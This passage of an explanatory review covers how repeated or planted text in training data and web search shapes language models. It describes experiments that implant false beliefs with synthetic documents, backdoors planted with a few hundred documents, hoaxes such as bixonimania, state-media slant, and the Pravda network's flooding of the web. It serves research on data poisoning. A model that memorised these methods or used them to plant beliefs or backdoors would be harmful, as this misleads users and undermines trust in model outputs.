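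Rewarding the tag-trained model for not citing its prompt made it more resistant to pushback, but it still did not match the separately trained models. Because this reward closely resembled the measure of belief, Sutradhar and Roger caution that good scores after this training may overstate how deeply the model holds a claim.

The tag-trained model gave up the false fact more easily in conversation than a model trained on the fact itself, but its activations did not show this weakness. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in readings from the middle layers. These words appeared often in the original model when its prompt contained a false fact. They appeared about as rarely in the tag-trained model as in the model trained on the fact itself. A low count of these words is therefore not enough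 to predict that a model will keep a belief when someone argues against it.

These comparisons involve one claim in a short instruction, not dozens of web pages repeating it. They still give reason to expect that a falsehood learned in training will be harder to correct in conversation than one the model has only received as input.

### Consistency, variety and credible sources

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents made training effective. They started with documents that supported the claim only vaguely, contradicted one another on details and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. Another language model then revised them, focusing on one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the invented background, or more direct in supporting the claim, greatly increased the trained model's belief in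 it. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Llama rated many of the final documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in tasks indirectly related to it. This agrees with the earlier finding that varied biographies helped models use facts that they could only recite after training on exact copies. A falsehood that appears in recipes, news reports and textbooks might therefore affect a model's answers to many more questions than a campaign that repeats one article.

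The apparent credibility of the sources had no clear effect. The results were about the same whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent authority may not have been the cause.

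This seems to conflict with the toy experiments on tagged sources, but those models had first learned which tag to trust, whereas Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever trust in institutions the model already had. Every version of their documents also supported the same claim. Respected sources might still matter if they contradicted the popular version in the same training text, which this experiment did not test.

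### Documents that label their own claim as false

Many web pages repeat a falsehood to correct it. In people, a cue that a statement is false can reverse the usual effect of repetition. Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings have a similar effect on models by adding a warning to the start of every document. The shortest warning said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

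The warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Even labelling each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did not reduce belief in plausible claims. The models could recognise the documents as false when the researchers asked about them directly, so they could understand the warnings, but the training still changed their answers.

A language model can in principle learn to give a claim only after a warning. But these experiments did little to encourage this, because they included no matching documents that gave the correct version without a warning. A model that learned to give the false claim in every context would have had almost the same loss as one that learned to give it only after a warning. On the web, accurate pages on the same subject might make the warning more useful for predicting which version follows.

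Slocum and colleagues found one method that prevented the model from adopting the false claims. They replaced the documents with conversations that included an instruction identifying the claims as false and telling the model to pretend they were true. The trained model did not favour the claims when the instruction was removed. The same approach with ordinary documents reduced belief but did not eliminate it. The researchers suggest that the instruction led the model to learn the claims as part of a role, which left its usual answers unchanged.

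A document that argues for a claim but carries a warning differs from a fact-check, which argues against the claim. gabeorosan, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, compared several ways of framing false documents in informal finetuning tests. A plain statement that the document was false again had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a rebuttal from a credible expert, lowered belief significantly. These results come from a short forum post, not a reviewed study, but they suggest that the form of a correction may matter as much as its presence.

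### Dilution with unrelated text

Training a model on documents about a single subject can make it bring up that subject unprompted. After training on a false account of how a drug for the nerve disease ALS won approval, a model mentioned the drug in answers to general questions about health policy. Slocum and colleagues found that mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made such mentions less common. Adding a marker to the start of each false document, and leaving the marker out of the training loss, reduced them further. The two measures together had little effect on how strongly the model favoured the claim when asked about it.

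*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly trained models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents, with those of the original models. The average difference on the first five tokens of random web text was often enough to identify the subject of the training. After training on false facts about baking, for example, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of these traces, but in some cases the model also learned the intended content less well.

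Dilution therefore reduces a model's tendency to bring up a claim in unrelated contexts more reliably than it reduces the model's tendency to treat the claim as true. The traces are also a reason for caution about experiments that use no unrelated text, including those of Churina and colleagues, because a model's strong tendency to bring up the subject may make the false statements seem to have a larger effect than they do.

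Training on one falsehood can apparently also make a model worse at separating fact from fiction on other subjects, a side effect that may be harder to notice. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real. Models trained on documents about one false fact had become worse at telling the two groups apart, but their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed.

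These experiments diluted the false documents far less than pretraining would. Slocum and colleagues usually mixed one web document with each false one. If the 5,000 pages on knuckles averaged 500 tokens each and appeared in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, there would be about six million tokens of other text for every token in those pages. A model trained on that corpus would have far more time to forget between exposures than the finetuned models had.

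## Counts of claims in training data, and errors that spread by accident

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how often a model would train on a claim. In observational studies, they take a model that has already been trained, count how often a fact or a pair of words occurs in its training text, and compare the count with the model's answers. This lets them cover thousands of facts and study ordinary web text rather than text written for an experiment.

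Common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways, which confounds the comparison. "Paris is the capital of France" is common, but it is also old, simple and true. Old facts have had more time to appear on web pages, and simple ones may be easier to learn from any given page. Truth is the most difficult confound because, if writers repeat accurate claims more often than inaccurate ones, a model that favored true claims would give the same answers to most questions as one that favored frequent claims.

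### Common facts and rare ones

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) applied the method to two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with software that recognises the names of people, places and things, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

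BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents contained the pair, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. A thousandfold increase in documents therefore little more than doubled accuracy, and repeated exposure had similarly diminishing returns in the insertion experiments. Accuracy also rose with model size, and on questions with more than 100,000 such documents, this model was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

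The counts of documents that mention both names are rough. The researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, these counts were a better guide to accuracy than counts of either name alone. When the two names appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents with only one of them no longer correlated with accuracy.

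Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder by looking at how well people answered Natural Questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. However, the human raters had a Wikipedia page in front of them, and pages on obscure subjects tend to be short. Their scores reflect how easy an answer is to find, which may have little to do with how easy it is to learn.

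A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the number of relevant documents in the training data affects accuracy. Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of filtered web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of C4, and trained another model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and only slightly on those that had few.

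So the models did learn these answers from documents that contained the pair. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of documents, because the second model's training data left out all of them for each question, along with much other text about the same people and places. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. The effect of this shorter training can't be measured from the rare questions, because both models did badly on them.

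The team counted only correct answers, and its counts ignore what a document asserts. In the knuckle example, this method would find 5,012 documents that mention both knuckle cracking and arthritis, without separating the 12 corrections from the 5,000 errors. Models clearly answer more accurately on subjects with more coverage, but these counts cannot establish which claim a model will repeat when documents conflict.

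Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts for the TriviaQA questions across five collections of training text. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, although different teams had gathered the collections in different ways. If popular errors follow the same pattern as these facts, a developer who trains a new model on another web corpus will probably get most of the same errors.

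The study also estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. That estimate is a poor guide to current systems because it extrapolates from models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. The link between frequency and learning has held up better in the 2025 studies of open models, although frequency is not the only influence on what they learn. Outsiders cannot repeat the count for most commercial chatbots because the developers keep the details of their training data secret.

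### Wrong answers from true pages

When two names often appear together in training data, a model can give a wrong answer even if every page is accurate. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but the place that appears most often with his name may be Chicago, where he made his career. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, where they asked whether models rely on such associations instead of the meaning of the sentence.

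Researchers gave 32 models sentences with a missing word, such as "Barack Obama was born in ___", and looked for three shortcuts. A model might repeat a sentence from its training text, predict the word that most often accompanies "was born in" regardless of the subject, or predict the word that most often accompanies "Barack Obama" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Retraining 32 models on altered text would have been impractical. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which, and used it to decide what to adjust for. The adjustment uses a standard formula:

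P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over all values of z

Y is the model's prediction, X is the suspected cause, do(X) means setting X by intervention, and z is the set of confounders. The formula compares facts with the same value of z, then averages the results, weighted by how common each value is.

In an invented example, half of the test facts concern famous people and half concern obscure ones. A model gets 80% of the famous facts right when the exact sentence was in its training text and 70% when it was not, compared with 30% and 20% for the obscure facts. If famous people account for 90% of the facts with an exact sentence but only 10% of those without one, the raw averages are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points. When famous and obscure facts are weighted equally, the averages are 55% and 45%. The sentence itself therefore accounts for 10 points of the raw gap, and fame accounts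 for the other 40.

The researchers found that the shortcuts had significant effects in the models they tested. The estimates depend on the accuracy of the graph, which the team built from its own assumptions, and a missing confounder could distort them. The models were also mostly of an older kind that fills gaps in sentences, rather than conversational assistants.

If newer models use the same shortcuts, some corrections could reinforce the errors they address. A page explaining that knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis mentions the two terms together, as the false pages do. A model that relied only on co-occurrence would move towards the error after training on either. Slocum and colleagues found that warning labels hardly reduced belief in plausible claims, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove that co-occurrence was the reason.

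Familiarity can also override evidence in the prompt. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested whether models could judge if one statement follows from another, and found two biases in three major model families. One is attestation bias, a tendency to rely on whether the model has memorized the second statement as true. For example, a biased model might accept that "Dante visited Rome" implies "Dante was born in Florence" because the second statement is familiar.

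The other, relative frequency bias, comes from word counts. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so assuming that the rarer word implies the more common one often works. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs. The assumption fails for "amble", which is also rarer than "run" but doesn't imply running. Both biases changed the models' behaviour considerably.

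*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method meant to use attestation bias instead of suppressing it. The model generates alternative versions of a question that involve real facts, and its answers to those versions serve as extra evidence for the original. This may help with a reasoning task, but it depends on the model's memorized facts being correct.

### Popular misconceptions

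*TruthfulQA* (2021), the benchmark of popular misconceptions, avoids the truth confound because the familiar answer to its questions differs from the correct one. It measures "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. The large models of the time were much less truthful than people when they answered without worked examples. *TruthfulQA* argues that larger models are unlikely to solve the problem, which makes sense if they are better at reproducing what people write.

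*TruthfulQA* covers popular misconceptions but does not count how often each one appears in a model's training text. Kandpal and colleagues had counts, but not for popular falsehoods. A study that counted pages for and against each misconception, then compared the ratio with a model's answers, would test much more directly whether repetition creates false beliefs. It would need software that can tell whether a page asserts or denies a claim, which is harder than finding two names in the same document.

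A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret. The questions have been public since 2021, so the model may have trained on them, and its developers may have corrected these particular errors in post-training. Even if neither happened, the benchmark's developers warn that a good score does not mean a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

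Accidents on the web can serve as natural experiments, which help isolate a cause even though nobody designed them as tests. A nonsense phrase is useful because a model can't have produced it for being true. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique, although scanning electron microscopy is.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, apparently through an unrelated mistake. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports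 that the publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in another article to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits this explanation.

A Russian chemist flagged the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum where scientists criticise published papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, suggested to Retraction Watch that a language model had learned it from a scan of a 1959 paper and reproduced it in text that other authors then plagiarised. This could explain the later papers, but those from 2017 and 2019 appeared before GPT-3.

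Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely prediction. The error also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

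Training explains at least the GPT-3 result, because that model worked without web search. It is less certain when the phrase entered the data, because GPT-3 had different training data from GPT-2 and BERT and was also much larger. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) points out that training on a text does not always lead to verbatim recall. GPT-2 may therefore have trained on the phrase without being able to complete it.

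The tests also can't show which page GPT-3 learned the phrase from. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* described them as seemingly proving Magazinov's theory, but GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from the scans, the Iranian papers or both. The tests don't establish that a language model wrote any of the 22 papers, either.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are separate models from GPT-3, so the error did reappear after new training, possibly because more papers contained it by then. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that it may now be permanent, but both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones. Completing a sentence from a paper also tests recitation, so a model could reproduce the error there and still explain, when asked directly, that no such technique exists.

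### An invented eye disease

Bixonimania was a deliberate hoax, but it was small enough to test how a few pages can affect language models. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up the eye condition, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began in early 2024 and published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed).

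The team made the joke obvious. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Chatbots still began to describe the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

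In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls describing red or pink eyelids to a chatbot. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and said she spent long hours in front of a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax around Common Crawl, expecting the pages to reach models through their training data. But the dates suggest that the chatbots retrieved the pages from the web for their first answers. The first blog post appeared in March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, and Copilot and Gemini were giving these answers within weeks. Developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it, whereas a chatbot with web search can use a new page almost as soon as a search engine finds it. In the same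 interview, she also says that chatbots take in live information from the internet.

Later answers could have come from training, retrieval or both. Telling these sources apart would have required asking the same questions with web search switched off, or comparing models whose training data ended before and after March 2024. The answers were published without either test. They are good evidence that a few pages can mislead a chatbot, but they don't establish that those pages changed any model's weights.

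The answers had changed by 2026. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* cites a report in *Nature* that Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease in March, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe. In April, after *Nature* publicised the hoax, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes. None mentioned bixonimania, and when asked about it directly, all three said it was not a real disease. New search results could easily explain such a quick change, though the companies may also have updated the models or corrected this answer by hand.

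### When a claim has no rival

Both errors began with only a few known pages, while the earlier calculations suggest that thousands of pages may fail to change a model's answers about a well-documented fact. Much of the difference comes from how many other pages contradict the claim, which may also explain why some backdoors need only a few hundred documents. Before the hoax, nobody had heard of bixonimania, so no page explained that it did not exist. A search for the name could return only the planted pages and anything that repeated them.

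The same few pages dominated answers to questions about the name, but medical sites offer many other explanations for sore eyes. That is probably why bixonimania appeared so far down the chatbot's list when the question was about symptoms.

Lack of competition does not fully explain how GPT-3 learned the microscopy phrase. Chang and colleagues' estimates of forgetting suggest that the effect of a handful of mentions spread over hundreds of billions of tokens would fade before it could build up. But GPT-3 was far larger than the models in that study, and larger models memorise text after fewer copies. The snippets from the original papers may also have been unusually strong cues. Nobody has published a count of the scans in Common Crawl, so it may hold many more copies than the two papers suggest.

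A common misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, appears on many more pages, but other pages contradict it, so counting the pages that repeat it is not enough to predict its effect.

News coverage of the hoax and an encyclopedia entry now identify bixonimania as fake, and models trained on recent web text will probably encounter these pages more often than the original posts. The microscopy phrase has been corrected more slowly. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, first defended its use in a 2024 paper as shorthand for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", and issued a correction only later.

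## Evidence from state-controlled media

A government that controls newspapers can have them all print the same text on the same day, and other websites then copy parts of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of whether such text changes what language models write. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

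The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a government has scripted or selected. Their Chinese collection contained 530,694 articles printed in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, which some of the team had earlier traced to scripts from the central government. The other 198,872 articles came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought and carries officially approved news.

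### State text in an open training corpus

The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. The researchers compared sequences of five words and counted a web page as a match if its similarity to a state-coordinated article was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked this cut-off by reading pairs of texts. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

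About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for pages that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, but was close to the overall rate for pages about football or the weather. The rates for the political pages matter more here, because a model learns what to write about the Communist Party mainly from pages that mention it.

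Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The list of such sites was incomplete, so the true share may be higher, but the sites with the most matches also included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article. CulturaX's developers had already deduplicated the dataset, so the remaining matches were largely official passages inside pages that otherwise differed. Blocking government websites would not remove most of these passages either.

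Waight and colleagues report that about 41 times as many documents matched text from state-coordinated media as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This ratio counts every page that shares text with state-coordinated media, but only the pages that Wikipedia itself hosts. When they searched CulturaX for text shared with Wikipedia articles, using the same cut-off, 0.13% of the documents matched. Comparing matches with matches gives a ratio of about 12, which is still large.

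### Recall of distinctive phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for indirect evidence that their models had trained on state-coordinated text. If a model correctly completes a phrase that has many possible endings, its training data probably included that phrase. The researchers selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted it as memorised if changing less than 40% of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real one.

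The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Lowering the permitted difference from 40% to 20% roughly halved the number of state phrases that counted as memorised.

Official slogans might simply be easy to guess. To test this, the researchers searched a sample of 9.5 million Chinese documents for other endings to the same ten opening words and calculated the entropy of each opening:

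H = −Σ p(ending) log p(ending), summed over all endings found

Entropy is zero if an opening always has the same ending and rises as the ending becomes harder to predict. The median was 0.836 for state-coordinated phrases and 0.002 for the others, so the state phrases were harder to guess. Their openings were also much rarer in the sample, with a median of 89 occurrences compared with 3,469. If recall simply followed frequency, the models would be expected to recall the state phrases less often. However, the companies' own training data may contain the two kinds of phrase in different proportions from the sample.

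A further test used three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had each printed on the same day. The five models together reproduced the second half of a passage closely enough to count as a match in 50 cases, 26 of them from Claude Opus. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus all continued a report on China's May 2015 interest rate cut with the correct new rates.

This is good evidence that the models trained on the wording of scripted news, but not that they learned anything false from it, since the report on interest rates was accurate. It also does not show how much scripted news the models trained on. The ordinary web phrases are an imperfect baseline because the models had probably trained on those too. Official articles published after the models' training ended would have been a better baseline.

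### Training a model on scripted news

In the third study, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on text they chose. The model's original data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, and a third on random Chinese pages from CulturaX, excluding those that resembled state-coordinated articles.

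All the versions then received the same post-training on about 6,700 examples, mostly in English. Each version answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training. If the extra text had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most about 3.3 million. Slocum and colleagues needed a similar number of tokens to plant a single false claim with synthetic documents.

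The random Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, but less so than scripted news, so Chinese text in general explains only part of the change. The unscripted articles, which matched the scripted ones in topic, year and length, had a smaller effect too, so the extra effect of scripted news is unlikely to come only from its subject matter, its date or its appearance in a state-controlled newspaper. However, the match was approximate, because categories such as "business and finance" were broad enough for the two sets of articles to cover quite different events.

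The differences were sometimes large. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country. But on a question about local elections, the model trained on web pages described China as having a multi-party system with free voting. Text outside the state-coordinated collection can therefore also lead a model to make doubtful claims about Chinese politics.

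Scripted news had a smaller effect when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese without changing their content. They did not test whether the slant would survive long further training on unrelated text. They also acknowledge that the text they added had the advantage of coming last, as in other experiments with continued training. They found similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, but they do not claim to have reproduced the way companies train their models.

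The design also does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the amount of favourable material and the variety of subjects grew during training along with the number of scripted documents. To isolate it, researchers would have to train one model on many copies of a few scripted articles and another on a single copy of each, with the same amount of critical text in both.

### The same question in two languages

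Scripted news had the strongest effect when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. Among the other languages tested, the effect was largest in Japanese and smaller in Korean, apparently because both share tokens with Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. This difference between languages suggested a way to test commercial models without access to their training data. If Chinese state media has influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

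In the fourth study, the researchers first tested GPT-3.5, following a preregistered plan. They asked the same questions in Chinese and English, translated each answer into the other language, and showed nine research assistants both answers in a single language, without saying which was the original. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other countries, which is indistinguishable from chance.

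Results varied by question around that average. Most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt for some questions about other countries and the answer to the English prompt for others. Changing the prompt language can therefore affect answers about other countries too, but not consistently in one direction.

A larger audit used language models instead of people as judges. These are the percentages of comparisons about China in which the judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable.

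| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet, 68.8% | Claude Opus, 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 72.6% | GPT-4o, 84.0% |

Larger models had a larger gap, which fits the earlier finding that they memorise more of their training text. But the models within each pair differ in more than size, so this is weak support. Answers in Chinese were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but showed no clear pattern for the United Kingdom and the United States.

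The judge models could themselves be biased, especially since GPT-4o judged answers from OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged those from Anthropic's. The researchers had the judge compare each pair once in English and once in Chinese, and corrected its results using a sample of human judgements, which made little difference. These checks and the separate human audit make it unlikely that the judges created the pattern for China. However, the percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a small difference in tone could count as much as a false statement.

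The fifth study repeated the audit with questions from real people. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese, so the gap is not limited to questions that researchers wrote.

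The researchers estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such prompts, 46 asked for a text such as a school essay or work document, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. A slant in a chatbot's output could therefore reach other readers through what users write with it, even if those users never ask for a political opinion.

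### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries whose main language has at least 70% of its speakers within their borders. Most Polish text probably comes from Poland, for example, but Spanish would be a poor choice for this test because people in many countries write in it. The researchers asked the same four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the country's main language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

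In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so. A general tendency for people to write favourably about their own country would not explain why the gap varied with press freedom.

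The researchers repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English to check whether English was responsible for the pattern. The pattern remained, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese. They also asked the models about the United States and China in the 37 national languages. Press freedom generally did not predict those answers in the same way, so the main result was not simply due to some languages producing more positive text about everything. However, answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China.

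Questions about political leaders produced much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions, particularly in the Claude models, which often gave no judgment of politicians. The evidence also comes from only 37 countries, six of which are in the index's lowest category (India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan). Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including how much text exists in their languages, and any of these could contribute to the correlation.

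Newer models have since replaced the commercial systems in these studies. Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase-recall tests, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study on current models, and provide the replication on a project website. The paper reports that the results held for the newest models at the time of publication. The slant has therefore reappeared in newly trained models. This does not establish that state-coordinated text is the cause, since developers may also have kept similar post-training methods from one model to the next.

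### Censorship and other rivals to repetition

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. State control includes both publishing favourable text and removing critical text, however, so censorship is a rival explanation to repetition.

Removing criticism and adding praise can have identical effects on a model that matches frequencies. Suppose 300 pages praise a government policy and 700 criticise it, so the model gives praise a probability of 30%. If censors remove 600 of the critical pages, the probability rises to 300/400, or 75%. The government could instead reach 75% by adding 1,800 pages of praise, for a total of 2,100 out of 2,800. Someone who saw only the model's answers could not tell which had happened.

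The experiment with Llama is the best evidence that publication has an effect separate from censorship, since the researchers added scripted news without removing any text. The language audits can't separate the two effects, because Chinese censorship also changes what text is available for training. The 37-country comparison can't separate them either, since its results were similar when the researchers replaced the press freedom index with other measures, including one of how often governments censor political information online.

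Ordinary differences between languages are harder to rule out. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to scripted news, and they may discuss different aspects of its politics. Training on the random web pages also made Llama more favourable to the government, even though those pages shared little wording with the state-coordinated articles. But the pages came from a censored web, so they do not show what Chinese writers would have published without state control. Some of the language gap could therefore come from genuine opinion, self-censorship or official ideas expressed in new words, and the studies do not measure how much each contributes.

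Developers' choices could also produce a language gap. If a company post-trains a model mostly in English, the model's Chinese answers may stay closer to what it learned in pretraining. The Llama experiment is consistent with this, since the effect was smaller after Chinese post-training. The favourable text would still be the source of the slant, but the company's choices would determine how much of it users see. A company could also hide the gap by translating every question into English before answering, but the state text would remain in the training data.

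Answers can differ more between developers than between languages. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, whether in English or Chinese. Language cannot explain this gap, since both models answered in the same one. The gap could come from DeepSeek's training data, from deliberate post-training to meet Chinese rules, or both.

The main audits measure how favourable a model's answers are, and a favourable answer can be accurate. Whether someone was "a good leader" has no single factual answer, so favouring praise is different from getting a date or a medical fact wrong. Waight and colleagues came closer to testing factual claims in a smaller study of childhood vaccines in 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose.

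The models gave the age in the US schedule for 65 to 78% of the questions. That schedule matches 43% of the official recommendations in the other countries, but even when the national recommendation differed, the models gave the US age 51 to 69% of the time. There was also evidence that a country's own schedule had more influence when few people elsewhere spoke its language.

Here, information that is probably common in the training data can replace a locally correct answer, even without propaganda. But the questions did not name a country, so the American age was not strictly wrong. Asking for the Polish or Vietnamese schedule would have tested whether the models had learned a false claim about that country or had defaulted to the American schedule because no country was named.

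## Deliberate flooding of the web, and repetition at search time

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued that a group of pro-Russian websites was intended for the software that collects text for language models rather than for human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of a claim online to change chatbots' answers.

Flooding the web could affect a model's answers through its training data or through the pages it retrieves when it searches. Almost all the evidence comes from chatbots that could search the web, so it is better evidence of what search finds than of what models have learned.

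### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels and translate it automatically. A French government agency, VIGINUM, first described it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites, each focused on a country, a language, a politician or an organisation such as NATO.

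The report estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers counted 2,134 articles published by ten randomly chosen sites in 48 hours and scaled this up to the whole network. One site, in Serbian, published 1,112 of those articles. Without it, the same method would give about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the site about the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The true figure was therefore probably higher than the report's estimate, though the sample is too small to say by how much.

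The total is also a poor guide to how often any one claim appears, because much of the material is ordinary news. In a sample of 100 articles that the US site published on one day in January 2025, 20 were about an air crash in Washington. The same English article often appears on many of the network's sites. Deduplication would reduce those copies to one, but translations into other languages would remain.

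If the articles averaged 500 tokens, a year's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token training corpus. That is far more text than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, but unlike those documents, many of the network's claims have competing text.

The American Sunlight Project inferred the intended audience partly from how badly the sites serve people, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. Few people visit them, and one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The project also considers two other motives that could coexist with grooming: to saturate the web so that people and other websites come across the material, and to make a story look as if many sources support it. The sites may also be poorly made simply to keep running costs low.

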